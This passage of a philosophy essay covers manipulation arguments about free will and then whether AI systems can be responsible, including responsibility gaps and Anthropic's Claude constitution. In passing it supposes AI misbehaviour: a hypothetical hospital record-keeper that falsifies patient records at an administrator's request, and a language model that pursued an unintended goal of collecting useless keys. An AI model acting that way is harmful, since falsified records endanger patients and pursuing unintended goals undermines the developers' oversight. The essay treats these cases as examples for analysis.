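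1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is neither free nor responsible when he acts.
2. No relevant difference exists between Ernie and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

Therefore, determinism rules out free and responsible action.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about compatibilism. Bradley's plain man was outraged that someone had calculated his life before he was born. Diana goes further by using such a calculation to choose what Ernie will do.

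Diana also has no reason to worry about how Ernie will turn out. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why, if she has really given Ernie free will, she isn't nervous that he will use it in a way she dislikes. He takes her calm as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. But a man who leaves his keys with an honest neighbour may be calm too, yet few people would infer that the neighbour can't steal. Todd could reply that the man is only very confident, whereas Diana has left nothing to chance. Even so, her calm directly shows only that she knows what Ernie will do. Whether he could do something else depends on what we hold fixed, as it did with Luther.

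Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias object that the argument needs a designer who can predict perfectly, and that even a deterministic universe may not allow one. Ismael's work on prediction from inside the world somewhat supports the second claim. But the argument may not need perfect prediction. De Marco and Cyr suggest adding a small chance that the manipulated person will faint just before deciding. The manipulator can't then be certain of the result, but if the person stays conscious and acts as planned, he seems no more responsible than in the original case.

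Mickelson (2020) objects to the argument's logic in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*. Even if both premises are true, they show only that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, and determinism might not be the reason. For example, freedom might require people to create themselves, in which case nobody would be free in any universe. Someone who accepts the premises would need a further argument to show that determinism rules out freedom.

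### Four ways to make a murderer

Derk Pereboom supplies one by moving from manipulation to ordinary life in small steps. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum with radio-like technology, producing his mental states from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but cannot control him directly.
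3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe and reasons in the same way.

In every case, Plum acts in character and on desires that he approves of. He responds to reasons in a sane pattern and can take moral reasons into account. Leading compatibilists had proposed these as conditions for acting freely. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is relevant, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond his control determined his decision in every case.

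In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna starts with the fourth case and reasons back to the first. In the fourth case, Plum is a normal adult who can feel guilt, resentment and gratitude. An open-minded person who is undecided about determinism should also be undecided about whether he is responsible. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, she should be equally undecided about the first case. McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility. He grants that people's reaction to the first case gives Pereboom some advantage. The steps between the cases work equally well in both directions, so the outcome depends on whether we are more confident about the man under remote control or the ordinary murderer.

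Compatibilists could instead look for a relevant difference between the cases. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* argues that a process involving direct manipulation does not count as an exercise of the victim's agency. Prediction from purpose gives this some support. In Pereboom's latest version of the first case, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. Otherwise, he would not have been selfish enough to kill. A friend who knew only Plum's character would not have expected him to kill Ms White. To predict the murder, the friend would have needed to know what the neuroscientists wanted, whereas in the second case knowing Plum's character is enough.

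McKenna warns that opponents can usually repair such an example. They might have the neuroscientists keep Plum selfish every day for years, until his friends could predict him well. Looking for interference with an existing character also doesn't help with Ernie, whose only character grew from Diana's zygote.

Stephen Kearns offers compatibilists a dilemma to use against all such arguments. If the manipulation removes responsibility, then manipulated people differ from ordinary ones and the second premise is false. If it doesn't, the person should still plainly not be responsible when we leave the manipulation out. Kearns thinks that without it, the intuition that they aren't responsible disappears.

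Cases involving chance are also a problem for Pereboom's explanation. In a case that De Marco and Cyr adapt from one of Mele's, manipulators change a kind woman named Paru in much the same way as Sally. Until the last moment, she could kill her neighbour Peter, kill his twin, or faint. She kills Peter. If she is not responsible, determinism cannot be the reason, and the case is a problem for many libertarians too. De Marco and Cyr add that nobody has found an equally convincing example involving chance in which the victim, like Ernie, had a designer from the start.

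### A genuine banknote and a perfect copy

Some compatibilists want to excuse Sally without excusing everyone. They hold that responsibility depends on a person's history as well as her present state of mind, just as a flawless copy of a dollar bill is counterfeit because of who printed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement describes several versions of this view. For John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person must have come to see herself as a fair target for other people's praise and blame, as children do when they grow up. Ishtiyaque Haji requires her values to be authentically hers, which rules out values that somebody beat into her. Mele requires that she not be acting on values that bypassed her capacity to assess them when she acquired them and that she now cannot shed.

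These conditions can lead to different conclusions about the same person. A man who has never accepted that anyone may blame him escapes responsibility on Fischer and Ravizza's account, but not on Mele's. Fischer still prefers a positive condition in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021). Sally is not responsible on any of the three accounts, but Ernie can meet their conditions, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities for her to bypass. Mele concludes that to resist the argument about Ernie, a compatibilist has to say that he is responsible.

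Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, imagines that a couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the ordinary way so that he will perform the act thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. A case without any manipulator supports the same conclusion. A freak electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman named Natalie overnight, just as the psychologists changed Sally, and she kills her neighbour. If we excuse Natalie, we can't be excusing Sally only because somebody planned what happened to her. On this view, it matters how an agent came to have a purpose, but not whether anyone intended her to have it.

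Real people sometimes change almost as suddenly. Some new parents and religious converts report that their values changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible for what they do. Defenders of the historical view can answer that a convert usually has months to examine her new values, whereas Sally killed George the same day.

McKenna suggests a compromise in which Sally is as responsible as Chuck for the killing, but Chuck is also responsible for the character he acted from. By the same reasoning, if someone had tampered with the doctor's brain, she would still deserve credit for each refusal but not for being honest.

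The philosopher Gary Watson discussed Robert Harris, a real murderer who killed two boys with extreme callousness and whose own life had been little but abuse, cruelty and detention. Watson observed that learning about this past makes people ambivalent about blaming Harris, but he did not say that it had left Harris incapable of responsible action. Nobody had designed Harris, and his past would not have made him harder to predict.

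### Quarrelling with someone and managing him

P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through such reactions. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it much more if it was contempt. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings also depend on what people's actions show about their attitudes to us.

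Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can remove resentment. "He was pushed" changes how we see the injury, but we could still resent the man on another occasion. "He's only a child" and "his mind has been systematically perverted" change how we see the person. We then tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and treat him as somebody to manage, cure, train or avoid. We can still fight or negotiate with such a person, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. The plea about a perverted mind fits Sally fairly well. It doesn't fit Ernie, since nothing in his story prevents him from having ordinary friendships and quarrels.

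Strawson thought that determinism, if true, would give us no reason to take the objective attitude towards everyone. We take it towards a deranged man because he is incapable of ordinary relationships, not because we have accepted a theory about what causes his behaviour, and determinism does not imply that everybody is deranged. Strawson also doubted that people could give up resentment and gratitude altogether, whatever theory they accepted. Pereboom could accept that people are unable to give up these attitudes and still ask whether the people we resent deserve our resentment.

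We can also take the objective attitude towards normal people for a while, to make policy, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement. Predicting people from their purposes is useful whether or not we take that attitude. A police negotiator may predict a hostage-taker accurately from what he wants and believes while treating him purely as a danger to control. The man's brother may use the same knowledge to plead with him. We can't infer from the accuracy of their predictions which of them has the right attitude.

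### Can an AI system be responsible?

Developers who retrain an AI system because it behaves badly are taking the objective attitude towards it. Early training gives the system aims before it can assess any, much as in Ernie's case, and later training may replace aims it already has, much as in Sally's. But developers foresee much less than Diana did; nobody intended a language model to collect useless keys, for example.

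If Ernie can be responsible even though Diana designed him, then having a designer does not by itself excuse a machine. The machine may still lack something else that responsibility requires. List argues that free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral cognition. He thinks that great apes probably meet his three conditions for free will, but that non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral cognition. He thinks AI systems with free will might eventually become candidates for responsibility.

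Language models' fluent discussion of moral questions is weak evidence of moral cognition if it doesn't affect what they do. Suppose a hospital's AI record-keeper can explain why falsifying a record is wrong but falsifies one whenever an administrator asks. It would fail one of the conditions Plum meets, which is being able to regulate his conduct by moral reasons. Testers could look for this ability by changing only the morally relevant facts, such as whether the false entry would harm a patient, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes.

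Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". He used List's three conditions, but List would drop the word "functional", because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. List also does not claim that current systems have free will.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They reserved free will for beings with special internal states like those of humans. Yet, as List points out, they granted that some artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, which is all that Hobart required. They would hold such a system accountable for harm, meaning that people might have to modify or remove it, without calling it responsible. In Strawson's terms, this is managing the system rather than blaming it.

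### Who answers for the harm?

If the record-keeper is not responsible, we may not be able to blame the people who made or used it either, according to an argument Andreas Matthias made in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

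But people can be at fault without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A man who lets a savage dog roam the streets is at fault when it bites someone, even though he couldn't know whom it would bite. Similarly, a company that runs a system a million times may be able to estimate how often it will do damage, even if it can't say when. The company also decides whether to release the system, how thoroughly to test it first and whether to withdraw it. If the company could have learned that its record-keeper gave in to administrators but did not check, Matthias's argument does not excuse it.

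Operators make choices of their own, as the hospital did when it let the system alter records without a doctor's approval. Sven Nyholm regards such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage, so the operator is a natural person to ask for an explanation. List replies that some systems may act on their own initiative for long periods, like a military drone that patrols a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. The drone's operator may have less control over each decision, but she still chose to send it out for that long.

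In some cases, everyone involved will have taken reasonable care. The law often makes manufacturers pay for the damage done by defective products, and employers for the wrongs their staff commit at work, whether or not they were careless themselves. Extending such rules to AI systems would compensate victims and give companies a reason to look for dangers, but it would not show that anybody deserved blame. Some philosophers would also hold the company itself responsible, apart from its staff. Kendy Hess argues that corporations act for reasons of their own and so are not puppets of outside forces.

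A company would be badly placed to answer a complaint by blaming its AI system. Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it. Todd finds it absurd for God to then blame Ernie, and thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. Matt King replies that this explanation misses what is peculiar about God's blame, because it would make anyone else's blame just as misplaced. On King's view, it could be wrong for God to blame Ernie even if Ernie's neighbours were entitled to. So even if an AI system became responsible for what it does, its developers would not necessarily be less responsible.

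### Writing down a character

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the values and character that it wants training to produce. The document compares guiding a model with clear rules and relying on the model's good judgement. Clear rules make the model's behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to detect, and make it harder for users to manipulate the model into doing harm. But rules cannot cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Good judgement adapts better to new situations but makes behaviour somewhat less predictable.

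Anthropic generally preferred judgement to rules, but it kept absolute rules against a short list of actions, such as helping to create biological weapons that could kill many people. It wants Claude to refuse these even when someone presents an argument that Claude cannot immediately answer. Such a rule is meant to settle the question in advance, like the resolution of the woman who has sworn off drink. To predict how Claude will respond to most other requests, a forecaster would have to know how it weighs one value against another, which is closer to knowing its character in Hobart's sense.

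The constitution also expresses the hope that Claude's choices can be its own even though training shaped them, since everyone's character comes from somewhere. Frankfurt made much the same argument about people. Pereboom would accept the premise but conclude that nobody, human or machine, deserves blame for acting from such a character.

Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in its constitution. It also does not treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on it helped produce that agreement. Someone who predicts Claude's behaviour from the constitution alone takes Dennett's design stance, since she assumes the training worked. To predict Claude from its own purposes, she would need to know which values it acts on when they conflict with what a user wants.
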